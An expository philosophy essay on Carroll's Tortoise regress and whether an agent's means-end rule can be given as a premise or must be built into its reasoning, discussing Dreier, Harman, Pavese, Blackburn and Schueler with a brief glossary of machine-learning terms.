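# Whether means-end reasoning can be given to an agent as a premise or must be built into how it reasons

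## The question, and what is needed to follow it

In means-end reasoning, which philosophers also call instrumental reasoning, an agent starts with an end and a belief about how to reach it, and moves from these to action. For example, Ann wants to catch the 9:00 train and believes that she must leave the house by 8:30 to catch it. If she leaves at 8:30, we can easily describe what happened by saying that she put her want and her belief together and acted. It is harder to describe what happened if she stays seated, because she seems to have the same want and the same belief.

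What else, if anything, does she need? Perhaps she needs to accept one more statement, such as that someone who wants an end should take the means to it. In that case, a friend could tell her so, and that ought to get her out of the house. Or perhaps no further statement will help, because what she lacks is part of how she reasons rather than a belief. The dispute comes from a logic puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a Tortoise accepts premise after premise but never draws the conclusion. People who build artificial agents face a similar choice when they decide what to put in a machine's stored information and what to put in the procedure that uses it.

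A familiar philosophical account, held by Humeans (after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume), explains action with only a desire and a belief. As Michael Smith summarises it in *The explanatory role of being rational*, an action is a bodily movement suitably caused by a desire that things be a certain way and a belief that the movement has some chance of making them so. Other movements merely happen to the person. "Suitably" means that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. Suppose Ann wants to catch a train and believes that leaving now might let her. The thought of missing it makes her so nervous that she spills her coffee, leaps up from the scald and runs out of the door at 8:29. Her desire and belief caused her to leave, but she did not leave in order to catch the train.

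Smith (2011) argues in *Beyond Belief, Desire, and Rationality* that two ingredients are too few even for the simplest action. The usual form of the two-part account comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. Smith prefers Carl Hempel's older version, from 1961, which includes a third item, the agent's capacity to be instrumentally rational. Naming this capacity leaves open what sort of thing it is, and whether Ann could get it by accepting something.

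### Ends, means and attitudes

An end is what an agent aims to achieve. Some writers use the word for an action (catching the train) and others for a state of affairs (Ann's being on the train at 9:00). In everyday speech, a means is often a tool, such as a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the word only for actions, intentions and choices, which may involve tools, and it describes several ways these can serve an end. They can cause it, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up. They can be part of it, as playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, or meet a precondition for it, as registering for a conference does for attending it. Leaving by 8:30 is a means of this last kind, because Ann will not be on the train unless she does it, though leaving does not by itself put her there.

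So Ann thinks leaving by 8:30 is a necessary means, though not a sufficient one, since she still has to get to the station. The necessity matters when we criticize her, because if she thought a taxi at 8:45 would also do, her sitting there at 8:30 would show nothing odd about her reasoning.

To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief can be wrong, for example if the railway has changed the timetable. To desire something is to want it, while intending to do something also involves having settled on doing it. In the encyclopedia's example, a person wants to own a BMW but has no intention of working the kind of job that would pay for one. He can go on wanting the car without being incoherent. The same is true of Ann if she would merely like to catch the 9:00. But she is means-end incoherent if she intends to catch it, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to leave,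 and does not intend to leave. Means-end coherence is the absence of that combination.

### Premises, rules of inference and regresses

A premise is something that an agent holds and reasons from. In logic premises are statements, but in the debate about Ann a desire may count as one too. A conclusion is what the agent arrives at. A rule of inference is a licence to pass from certain premises to a certain conclusion, and it is not itself one of the premises. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which takes "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". For instance:

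- Ann is going to catch the 9:00.
- If Ann is going to catch the 9:00, she will leave by 8:30.
- So she will leave by 8:30.

The argument has two premises. Modus ponens is what permits the word "so".

Modus ponens permits anyone who has the premises to draw the conclusion, but it does not require them to draw it or identify which of the many permitted conclusions are worth drawing. A rule like this also has a corresponding statement, formed by joining the premises with "and" and placing "if" before them and "then" before the conclusion: if P, and if P then Q, then Q. This statement is true whatever P and Q may be. It matches the rule so closely that it is easy to assume an agent who accepts the statement thereby has the rule.

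The conclusion of the example is also just a statement. Ann could believe that she will leave by 8:30 and do nothing about it, and she would simply be mistaken about herself. Means-end reasoning has to end in an intention or in a movement towards the door, and philosophers dispute whether reasoning modelled on modus ponens can produce either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines a regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to or generates the next. Many regresses are harmless. For example, every natural number has a successor, which is a natural number with its own successor. The same structure can be objectionable when the subject changes. If every event had an earlier event as its cause, there would be infinitely many past events, and physics gives some reason to doubt that there has been enough time for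 them.

The regresses that matter for Ann go wrong in another way. Suppose a woman borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from his neighbour, who borrowed it from hers, and so on without end. The woman has gained a bag of sugar, though nobody has lost one. If the line ended with someone who had sugar of his own, we could say where the bag came from. Because it never ends, each lender only moves the question back to the next. A regress is vicious in this sense when it is meant to accomplish something, but each stage depends on the next to accomplish it.

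Whether a regress is vicious can therefore depend on what we want to explain. Each borrower has the bag because the next person lent it, but that doesn't explain why there is any sugar in the line at all. Ricki Bliss likewise concludes that a chain in which each thing owes its existence to another is benign if we want to know why a particular member exists, but vicious if we want to know why anything does. There is no single test for viciousness. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that sometimes the only fault is extravagance, which we have to weigh against whatever the theory gains.

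Suppose Ann needs an extra item to get from her chair to the door, but that item works only with a second of the same kind, the second only with a third, and so on without end. Then she never gets up. A different series begins once she has left, since it is then true that she left, true that this is true, and so on. This series is also endless, but it is harmless because she was already out of the house when it began.

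### A sentence, an event and a mechanism

People use the phrase "means-end reasoning" for three different things, and much of the confusion about Ann comes from sliding between them.

The *means-end principle* is a sentence, roughly "if you have an end and believe that an act is a means to it, take the means". Kant's version is about what a person wills. He wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". James Dreier's version is about what a person desires. Versions also differ in whether they cover only necessary means, and in whether they say what one ought to do or what a rational person does.

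The *means-end step* is the event in which Ann, at about 8:30 on a particular morning, goes from having her end and her belief to intending to leave, or to leaving.

The *combining rule* is whatever mechanism in Ann brings the step about. It might be a habit, a capacity or some arrangement of her nerves, and it might conceivably work by using a sentence she has memorised.

Each can occur without the others. Ann can sincerely recite the principle, word for word, from her chair at 8:40. A small child who drags a stool to the kitchen counter to reach the biscuits has taken a means-end step, but has probably never come across the principle. A mechanism can be in working order but inactive, as Ann's is when she is asleep. Her dash from the hot coffee looks like a means-end step from the outside, because she has the end and the belief and she leaves, but whatever normally connects them played no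 part.

We should be careful about treating the step as an event. Cox (2020) examines a thesis he calls constitutivism about instrumental desire, whose most prominent defender is Smith. On this thesis, Ann's wanting to leave by 8:30 consists, at least partly, in her wanting to catch the train and believing that leaving is the way to do it. Her want for the means would then not be a wholly new state that her reasoning has to produce. The step might instead come later, between wanting to leave and intending to, or between intending to leave and standing up. The Ann in the hall would still differ from the Ann in the chair.

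### Four questions in one

Must the combining rule be built into an agent? The question sounds like a single one with a yes or a no for an answer. It contains at least four:

1. What has to be present in an agent for the means-end step to occur?
2. What makes the step correct when it does occur?
3. How could an agent that lacks the combining rule come to have it?
4. In what form does the agent hold it: as a sentence, or in some other way?

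Only the question of what has to be present concerns causes at the moment of action. Davidson says two ingredients are needed, and Smith says three. To settle the question for a given agent, one would want to remove or add an ingredient and see whether the agent still gets to the door.

A step in reasoning can occur without being correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions about correctness: whether someone's attitudes fit together, and whether she has reason to do what she does. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent when he sets about mixing it with tonic, but on many views he has no reason to do so. Likewise, if the railway has cancelled the 9:00 without Ann's knowledge, her leaving is coherent, but on many views she has no reason to leave. Philosophers also dispute whether there is any reason to be coherent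 as such, beyond the reasons for and against particular ends. A complete account of what goes on inside Ann would not settle that dispute, because she may have the capacity to take means to her ends and still sensibly ask why she should exercise it.

The phrase "built in" is most misleading about how an agent comes to have the rule, because it suggests that the rule was there from the start. Ann might have been born with her combining rule or acquired it from years of missed trains, and either way it would be just as much a part of how she now reasons. She might also have got it by *adoption*, which is coming to reason by a rule because one has accepted a statement of it. It is much harder to say whether adoption is possible for a rule this basic than for a rule of chess, since a person who adopts a rule of chess already reasons in many other ways.

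As for form, an observer can use the principle to describe what Ann does, and the description can be accurate every morning whether or not the sentence stating the principle is anywhere in Ann.

The answers can combine in ways that a plain yes or no would hide. Someone might hold that desire and belief are not enough for the step, that children get the missing part from their parents' instructions, and that the instructions do not survive in the adult as a sentence. On that view, the rule is built in by adulthood but not at birth. Someone else might hold that the rule is innate and takes the form of an inner sentence, but deny that Ann has any reason to follow it.

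### Terms from computing

With artificial agents one can often inspect the parts, and a handful of terms for those parts come up repeatedly.

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer carries out, and *data* are what the instructions operate on. Whether a file counts as a program or as data depends on how it is used, so the same file can be data when another program reads it and a program when the computer runs it.

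The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines *weights* in its glossary as the numbers that give the strength of the connections in a neural network, a kind of model that learns patterns from data by adjusting those connections. *Activations* are the temporary values the network computes from its weights and a particular input.

*Training by reward*, or reinforcement learning, changes a model's weights by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Nobody has to write down a rule for producing the desirable outputs.

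A *prompt* is an input, such as a piece of text, that a system processes to generate an output. It affects the system's activations but not its weights.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model after its main training. For example, a general model can be fine-tuned on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across prompts.

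## Carroll's Tortoise: adding premises never yields the conclusion

Lewis Carroll wrote the *Alice* books and was also a mathematician and logician. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, borrows his two characters from Zeno, the ancient Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise after all and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps. It consists of a small piece of Euclid's geometry:

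- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that the conclusion Z follows from the premises A and B, so anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not yet accept Z. The first accepts that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but doubts A and B. The second accepts A and B but not that conditional. Achilles agrees that neither reader is yet logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and use logic to force it to accept Z.

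Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing conditional:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that it must now accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, and that someone who failed to see its truth might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles admits this, so he writes down one more:

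- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well, and asks what happens if it still refuses to accept Z. Achilles replies that Logic would force it to. The Tortoise has him write that down too, as E, which is D with one more premise in the "if" part. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts 1,001 steps so far and says there are several million to come.

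The Tortoise accepts every premise and conditional that Achilles puts to it, and never takes one back. It doesn't deny Z, but it doesn't accept Z either. Achilles gets into trouble because he gives two inconsistent answers. He first says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z, then agrees that a reader who accepts A and B but not C is not yet bound to accept Z. That makes accepting C a condition of being bound, and by the same reasoning accepting D becomes a condition of being bound by A, B and C. Achilles could have kept to his first answer, but the Tortoise would still not have accepted Z.

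The regress is vicious in the same way as an endless chain of people who must each borrow sugar from the next. Achilles adds each conditional to get the Tortoise to accept Z, but each can do this only if the next is added too.

Bernard Bolzano gave a similar argument in 1837, before Carroll. Kappes (2024), in *Bolzano’s Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles*, reconstructs the passage, in which Bolzano asks what makes a truth true. Suppose the complete answer must include both the other truths from which this truth follows and the rule by which it follows. Then the truth follows from this larger collection by a further rule, which must also be included, and so on. Bolzano doesn't need a reasoner like Carroll's Tortoise, who resists the conclusion, because his question isn't about persuading anyone.

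### Axioms without a rule

We can get the same result in a formal logic. The *axioms* of a logic are statements that we may write down at any time. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the logic's rules, and a *theorem* is the last line of a proof. If a logic has axioms but no rules, every line of every proof is an axiom, so its only theorems are its axioms. Adding more axioms, even infinitely many, makes no other statement a theorem. We could add Z itself, but then we would be assuming it. *Carroll's Paradox*, an article on the mathematics website Platonic Realms, makes the same point that a logic needs an exact mechanism for deducing consequences as well as axioms to deduce them from.

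A single rule changes the situation a great deal. Suppose we have modus ponens and would also like a rule that takes us from "P and Q" to "P". We can add an axiom instead:

1. P and Q. (premise)
2. If P and Q, then P. (axiom)
3. P. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

This does whatever the extra rule would have done, but takes one more line. We can also go in the other direction, from a derivation to a conditional, by the *deduction theorem*. It holds for the standard form of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") in which modus ponens is the only rule. If we can derive Q from P together with other premises, then we can derive "if P then Q" from those other premises alone. In symbols, if Γ, P ⊢ Q, then Γ ⊢ P → Q, where Γ is any collection of other premises, ⊢ means that the right side can be derived from the left, and → means "if … then". Every step that the logic allows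 therefore has a matching conditional, and modus ponens lets us use that conditional as if it were a rule.

Now try the same trade on modus ponens itself. We delete the rule and add the matching axiom:

1. P. (premise)
2. If P then Q. (premise)
3. If P, and if P then Q, then Q. (axiom)

To write Q on the next line, we would have to pass from the "if" part of line 3 to its "then" part, and we have just deleted the rule that let us do so. Line 3 corresponds to Achilles's C, and a longer conditional on line 4 would correspond to D. So we can reduce the rules to one, but we can't remove them all. We can do without axioms, however. Logicians often use a system called natural deduction, which has only rules for making assumptions and drawing conclusions from them.

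A formal rule still does not make anyone draw a conclusion. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, suggests that we can model modus ponens as a set of pairs, each consisting of premises of the right form and their conclusion. This set determines which lists count as proofs, whether or not anybody ever writes one. The Tortoise could have the complete set without inferring anything from it.

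### What Achilles means by "must"

Achilles keeps saying "must", and he uses the word for three different claims:

- A and B entail Z, meaning that A and B cannot be true while Z is false.
- Someone who believes A and B ought to believe Z.
- Someone who believes A and B will believe Z.

He starts with what must be true, moves on to what the Tortoise must accept, and ends with Logic forcing it to.

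A and B would entail Z even if nobody had ever thought about equality or triangles. Some interpreters think Carroll doubted even this. Crawford, in *Carroll's Regress and Strict Monism*, reads the Tortoise as asking what makes Z follow at all, and reads Carroll as rejecting the idea of logical consequence because nobody can explain it. This reading is hard to reconcile with how readily the Tortoise grants C and D. The Tortoise is, however, a counterexample to the claim that anyone who believes A and B will believe Z.

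Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that the remaining claim, about what one ought to believe, does not follow from the entailment. In his view, reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can mean removing them as well as adding them. Suppose a friend believes that Ann is going to catch the 9:00 train, and that if she is, she will leave by 8:30. At 8:40 he finds her in her chair. Modus ponens is still valid, but he should stop believing that she is going to catch the train rather than conclude that she left by 8:30. In the same way, someone who measured the triangle and found its sides unequal could give up A or B instead of accepting Z.

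Harman gives other exceptions. Our beliefs entail endless trivialities, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and storing them all would waste a finite mind's memory. A conclusion can also be less likely than any of its premises. If two independent beliefs each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81%.

The Tortoise has no good excuse for not accepting Z. It has no evidence against Z and no doubts about A or B, and it can't easily say that Z isn't worth thinking about, since Achilles is asking about it. But to claim that the Tortoise must accept Z, Achilles needs a requirement without exceptions, and "believe whatever your beliefs entail" has exceptions. A weaker requirement, not to believe A and B while denying Z, wouldn't help him, because the Tortoise hasn't denied Z. And if Achilles did find the right requirement and stated it, the Tortoise could accept it as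 another premise and still not accept Z.

### A premise that mentions itself

Perhaps the trouble is only that the list never ends. C is about A and B but not about C, so there is always a larger set of premises to ask about. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, considers what would happen if Achilles offered a premise that covers itself:

- C′: If A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

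Suppose the Tortoise accepts A, B and C′, and then asks for the conditional that leads from all three to Z. That conditional is C′, which it has already accepted, so Achilles has no further premise to write down.

Statements of this form can be used to prove anything. Let M be the statement "if A and B and M are true, the moon is made of green cheese". Assume A, B and M. By M, the moon is made of green cheese. This shows that if A, B and M are true, the moon is made of green cheese, which is M itself. So we have proved M without assuming anything, and given A and B, it follows that the moon is made of green cheese. This is a version of Curry's paradox. Simchen avoids it by using two premises, each of which mentions the other instead of itself. Kappes also defends a self-referential solution to both Bolzano's regress and Carroll's.

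If a repair of this kind works, the list of premises ends after a few entries, but the Tortoise has still not accepted Z. The Tortoise contradicts itself only if we assume, as the story does, that anyone who withholds assent from Z must also withhold it from some conditional. A Tortoise that accepted every conditional but did not go on to infer Z would be consistent. Simchen recognises that the Tortoise could still fail or refuse to draw the conclusion, but thinks this has little philosophical interest, because we cannot make sense of someone who acknowledges a licence to infer without treating the inference as licensed. That argument may answer a sceptic about rules, but it does not get the Tortoise to Z, because someone can treat an inference as licensed and still not make it. So the endless list was not what stopped the Tortoise from reaching Z.

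### Accepting a rule

The usual diagnosis is that Achilles mistook a rule for a premise. Pavese traces this diagnosis to Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1903 that we need the notion of "therefore", which is quite different from the notion of "implies". On this view, Achilles kept adding statements about what implies what, when the Tortoise needed to draw the conclusion, which is the step that "therefore" marks.

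Harman tests the diagnosis by supposing that the Tortoise agrees to accept a rule, "From A and B, infer Z". He is sure that it would still refuse to accept Z. One might object that the Tortoise has then not really accepted the rule, because accepting a rule of inference means being disposed to infer in accordance with it. Harman agrees that a reasoner needs such a disposition as well as premises. But he denies that the story reveals anything special about logic, because we need such a disposition just as much to draw conclusions in chemistry.

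Saying that the Tortoise lacks a disposition may not explain why it fails to draw the conclusion. Pavese, following Paul Boghossian, presents a dilemma. If following modus ponens is only being disposed to conform to it, we have redescribed what we wanted to explain. If it is being guided by a grasp of the rule, the Tortoise has to work out that a general rule applies to A and B in particular, which looks like another inference. The complaint about mere dispositions seems less serious if we are asking what causes the step. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile tells us little, but we can go on to describe the structure that makes it fragile. Likewise, we can ask what in a reasoner underlies the disposition to infer.

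Another response, *logical expressivism*, holds that knowing a principle such as modus ponens is having a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises, rather than believing something true. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some argue that moral judgments cannot be beliefs because they move us to act and beliefs alone do not. Similarly, the Tortoise's beliefs about what follows from what do not move it to draw the conclusion, so perhaps it needs an attitude of a different kind.

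In *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, Besson (2019) rejects the argument that only expressivism can get us out of the regress. She defends the view that knowing a logical principle is a cognitive state. One of the resources she mentions is the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge that something is so, with a special relationship to action.

We can also test expressivism in the way that Harman tested rules. The Tortoise could have the attitude of favouring concluding Z from A and B and still not do so, just as someone can favour getting up early and not do it. The expressivist may reply that the right attitude includes a readiness to draw the conclusion. But someone who thinks the state is a belief can say that believing the principle includes the same readiness. The readiness is what gets the reasoner to Z, and we have no reason from this argument to think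 that only an attitude could include it.

A year earlier, in *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, Besson had argued that the regress establishes nothing of substance about how knowing a principle connects with using it, unless we add contentious assumptions. Carroll builds one such assumption into the dialogue, where the Tortoise accepts C but nothing else about it changes. If accepting C had started the Tortoise inferring, Achilles would have had no more premises to write down. So we can conclude that adding C as a premise is not enough by itself to make the Tortoise draw the conclusion, but this leaves open whether someone could acquire a rule by accepting a statement of it.

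### Inputs and structure

Suppose a depressed person has a happy thought, and this always brings on an unhappy one. One thought has led to another, but it would be odd to ask whether he was justified in moving between them, as we can always ask about reasoning. Pavese (2021) tries to explain this difference in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*. A popular explanation is what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, on which a person is reasoning only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. The depressed person does not take his happy thought to support the unhappy one. But if taking is a belief, and this belief works like another premise, the regress returns, because the reasoner now has to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion.

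Pavese keeps the condition but denies that taking the premises to support the conclusion works like a premise. She compares reasoning to a machine with two wheels, in which four turns of the left wheel produce eight turns of the right. The factor of two explains the result as much as the four turns do, but it is part of how the machine is built rather than an input. Pavese calls the turns an *input basis* and the factor a *structural basis*. In Carroll's example, the beliefs in A and B would be input bases, and taking them to support Z would be a structural basis.

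Her evidence comes partly from the word "therefore". Someone who says "Mary is English. Therefore, she is brave" presupposes that being brave follows from being English, but does not assert it. In the dialogue, the Tortoise challenges what Achilles presupposes, and Achilles responds by turning it into a premise. That gives him a new argument, with a new presupposition for the Tortoise to challenge. He can make any presupposition explicit, but he can never reach an argument that has none. Plumer (2023) holds a related view in *Carroll's Regress Times Three*, that a person who gives an argument is committed to the idea that the premises support the conclusion but does not claim that they do.

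This explains well why Achilles can never finish, but it is less clear why taking A and B to support Z should lead anyone to conclude Z. The factor of two works because parts of the machine push against each other, and it is neither true nor false. Pavese's taking has to be something a person can be right or wrong about, because that is how she explains why we can criticize reasoning. It also seems possible to take A and B to support Z, even correctly, and still not conclude Z. Pavese could reply that such a person does not yet have the taking as part of the structure of their reasoning. We would then want to know what having it there involves, apart from concluding Z.

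Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, prefers to drop the Taking Condition. Inference is then "blind", meaning that a person can move from A and B to Z without any view about whether A and B support Z. The argument for this is largely by elimination. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, it threatens to become another premise, and if it is not a belief, it is hard to say what it is. Blind inference avoids the regress because it gives Achilles nothing further to write down. Pavese objects that it also gives up the explanation of why we can criticize reasoning but not the depressed person's train of thought. Her objection concerns what makes the move from A and B to Z a piece of reasoning, and gives no reason to doubt that a blind reasoner would make the move.

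## Ann, who lacks the means-end rule, and the desire that does not help her

Achilles is trying to get the Tortoise to believe something. In the 1990s several philosophers asked what becomes of Carroll's puzzle when the aim is to get someone to do something, such as leave for a train. The best-known argument of this kind is James Dreier's, in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's version of the means-end principle, which Dreier calls M/E. It amounts to this:

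- M/E: Anyone who desires to ψ, and believes that by φ-ing she will ψ, ought to φ.

Let ψ be catching the 9:00 and φ be leaving now. Ann desires to catch the 9:00 and believes she will catch it by leaving now. So by M/E, she ought to leave now.

In this debate, a Humean holds that all reasons for acting rest on desires. Humeans often ask why a person who doesn't care about morality should do what it requires, and they answer that she has a reason to do so only if it would get her something she wants. Dreier asks the same question about M/E by imagining an agent who does not accept it. Suppose Ann is such an agent. She wants to catch the train and is sure that leaving now would get her there in time, but she doesn't treat either the desire or the belief as bearing on whether to leave. If a rule gives a person reasons only when she has a suitable desire, perhaps Ann lacks a desire to comply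 with M/E.

### Three rounds

Suppose we give Ann the desire to comply with M/E. It is a desire for an end, like her desire to catch the train, so she also needs a belief about how to achieve it. Given what she already wants and believes, M/E requires her to leave now, so we can give her the belief that she will comply with M/E by leaving now.

Ann now has a second desire and a second belief, and they fit M/E as well as the first pair did. This time ψ is complying with M/E, and φ is still leaving now. Someone who follows M/E would leave on the basis of this pair, but would already have left on the basis of the first. Since Ann doesn't follow M/E, we have to add something to connect the second pair to her leaving, and we can try the same remedy again.

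| Round | Ann desires | Ann believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | to catch the 9:00 | that by leaving now she will catch the 9:00 |
| 1 | to comply with M/E as it applies to her starting desire and belief | that by leaving now she will do so |
| 2 | to comply with M/E as it applies to the desire and belief of round 1 | that by leaving now she will do so |
| 3 | to comply with M/E as it applies to the desire and belief of round 2 | that by leaving now she will do so |

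If ψ₀ is catching the train, then ψ₁ is complying with M/E as it applies to ψ₀, ψ₂ is complying with M/E as it applies to ψ₁, and so on. In every row n, Ann desires to ψₙ and believes that by φ-ing she will ψₙ. She needs M/E to get from any of these rows to φ-ing, and she doesn't accept M/E.

Ann's problem already arises in round 1, where the new desire stands in the same relation to leaving as the old one did. One might object that the later rows are artificial, because a desire to comply with M/E would normally cover every case, including that desire itself. If so, rounds 2 and 3 give Ann nothing new and the list ends at round 1. But she is still in her chair, just as the Tortoise had still not accepted Z when Achilles's list ended with a premise that mentioned itself.

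The table supports two arguments. The first is about what gets Ann to leave. If she doesn't move from desires and beliefs to action, giving her another desire and another belief won't make her act. The second is about whether she has a reason to leave, and Dreier's conclusion is also about reasons. Suppose her desire to catch the train gives her a reason to leave only if M/E applies to her, and M/E applies to her only if she desires to comply with it. Then we have to explain how this further desire gives her a reason to do anything, and the explanation has to mention M/E again.

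### What is special about the rule

With other rules, a desire can help. Suppose Ben sees no point in the rule that one should write thank-you letters, but his grandmother sends money to the grandchildren who write them. Ben wants the money, believes that he will get it by writing, and writes. He could also write because he had simply come to want to follow the rule. In each case, the desire leads Ben to follow the rule because he already does what he sees will get him what he wants.

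So a Humean can ask what desire gives someone a reason to follow the rule about thank-you letters, or a moral rule, and whether she has a reason depends on the answer. Citing a desire doesn't help with M/E. Dreier concludes that M/E has a special status. The reason to follow it can't depend on a desire, since a person to whom it did not apply would get no reasons from any of her desires and so, for a Humean, would have no reasons to act at all.

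This conclusion matters to the dispute about morality because Humeans doubt that moral rules give reasons to people who don't care about them, but assume that people have reason to pursue what they want. *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999) notes that most opponents of Humeanism accept the burden of proof, and asks whether anything about the view justifies this advantage. Dreier's argument offers a justification. Humeans usually demand that a desire support a rule, but they are not being arbitrary when they exempt M/E, because it is the one rule that a desire can't support.

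Accepting M/E in the relevant sense doesn't require being able to state it. Jollimore points out that Ann need not acknowledge the principle, as long as she is motivated to act as it requires. A child who drags a stool to the counter to reach the biscuits therefore accepts M/E and Ann does not, though Ann could probably explain it better.

### Railton and Blackburn

Peter Railton's *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997), which appeared in the same volume as Dreier's paper, uses Carroll's puzzle. Railton takes it as obvious that rational agents adjust their means and ends to each other. A requirement is hypothetical if it applies to a person only because of some aim she has, as the requirement to practise scales applies to someone who wants to play the piano well. The requirement to take the means to one's ends looks like the model for all such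 requirements. But if it were itself hypothetical, it would apply to Ann only because she had a further aim, such as being a person who takes the means to her ends. We would then have to ask why she should take the means to that aim.

Railton's version differs from Dreier's mainly in scope. Railton discusses belief as well as action, while Dreier is concerned with what a Humean about practical reasons can say. The chapter *Constructivism and particularism* holds that the Tortoise's lesson carries over directly between action and belief, perhaps because reasoning about what to believe is already reasoning about what to do, namely what to do with our beliefs.

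Simon Blackburn draws a different lesson in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995). He argues that facts and reason can never settle what a person wills without something else that neither of them controls. Ann's friend can tell her more about the timetable and what it gives her reason to do, but according to Blackburn, this won't get her out of the house unless something in her is already inclined that way. Dreier finds a rule that applies to Ann whatever she wants, but Blackburn sees a limit on what any rule can do, and a reason to return to Hume's view that only passions move us.

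Pascal Engel's *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can Logic Move the Mind?", 1998) also takes the Tortoise's side. It argues that no norm of reasoning or conduct can by itself move the mind, and that only the brute force of belief can. But it adds that we need not give up the normative force of principles such as modus ponens. A rule can be a correct standard for judging what people do even if it doesn't make them follow it.

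Blackburn's extra ingredient has to be an inclination that already leads Ann to act when she sees how to satisfy it. One more desire in the sense of Dreier's table would not be enough, because she already wants to catch the train and has done nothing about it. But an inclination like that includes a combining rule, whether or not we call the whole thing a passion.

### Mrs Ganderhoot at the kerb

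G. F. Schueler also published a practical version of Carroll's dialogue, in which the person who fails to act accepts every "ought" that anyone offers him. He is about to cross a busy street on his way to the library. Old Mrs Ganderhoot, who has been standing on the corner in the rain for some time, points out a series of facts about the situation, (a) to (g), and he sincerely accepts them all. She then gets him to agree to three further claims:

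- (h) Other things being equal, he morally ought to help her across.
- (i) Since there is no moral reason not to help her, morality requires him to do it.
- (j) Since there is no other reason not to help her either, he ought, all things considered, to help her.

He agrees to (j) as readily as to the rest, and then sprints across without her.

Schueler asks what (h) adds to Mrs Ganderhoot's case. He takes (h) to mean that the man has a reason to help her. But that reason is that she has been standing in the rain, along with the other facts in (a) to (g). Those facts make (h) true, so (h) does not give him another reason.

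If (h) did give him another reason, a complete list of his reasons would have to include it, and the longer list would support a new "ought" judgment, (h′), which would be true because of (a) to (h). If (h) is a further reason on top of the facts that make it true, then (h′) must be one as well, and so on without end. The same argument applies to (j). An "ought" judgment is like the total on a bill, which is true because of the items above it and is not owed on top of them. Reading out the total can still help someone who hasn't added up the items, and Schueler allows that Mrs Ganderhoot might persuade a man who hadn't noticed what the facts amounted to, but this man already has.

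Schueler's regress concerns how strong the case for helping is, while Dreier's concerns what connects a desire to a reason or an action. The two are connected because M/E ends with the word "ought". Suppose Ann did reason in accordance with M/E, so that whenever she wanted something and saw what would get it, she concluded that she ought to do that. At 8:30 she would conclude that she ought to leave. She would then be in the same position as the man once he has agreed to (j), and she could still stay in her chair. So the combining rule Ann needs has to go further than M/E as Dreier words it, and end in her leaving, or at least in her intending to.

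The online essay *Created Already In Motion* describes the missing part as a process. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks would be "fuzzle", and that there is a toddler on the tracks. Even if the mind can do modus ponens, these beliefs won't lead to action unless it also has a process that takes whatever it believes to be fuzzle and passes it to the system that controls action. The essay calls such a process a "dynamic", meaning something that happens in a mind over time rather than data the mind stores. A description of the dynamic on a piece of paper does nothing. Adding that description to the mind's beliefs would also have no effect unless something in the mind already acted on descriptions of that kind.

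Schueler doesn't think his case reveals a special weakness in moral or practical judgments. People also fail to believe what they admit they ought to believe, for example because the evidence damages a friend's reputation. We criticize doubts and fears in the same terms. Someone who hears how bad his car's engine sounds, for instance, ought to doubt that it will get him into town. If such judgments can be plainly true even when people fail to comply with them, Schueler sees no reason why "he ought to help her across" cannot be true as well.

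### How much Ann has to lack

Most people who stay in their chairs are not like Dreier's agent. Suppose Ann usually takes the means to her ends but tends to dawdle on cold mornings. She is embarrassed and wants to become someone who follows through on her plans. This desire is very close to a desire to comply with M/E, and it might well get her out of the house. Wallace (2001) discusses philosophers who explain rational action by a higher-order desire of this kind, the desire to do what one ought. Dreier's argument doesn't show that such a desire is useless to this Ann, because she can act on it as she does on most of her others. The argument applies only to an Ann who cannot get from any desire to action.

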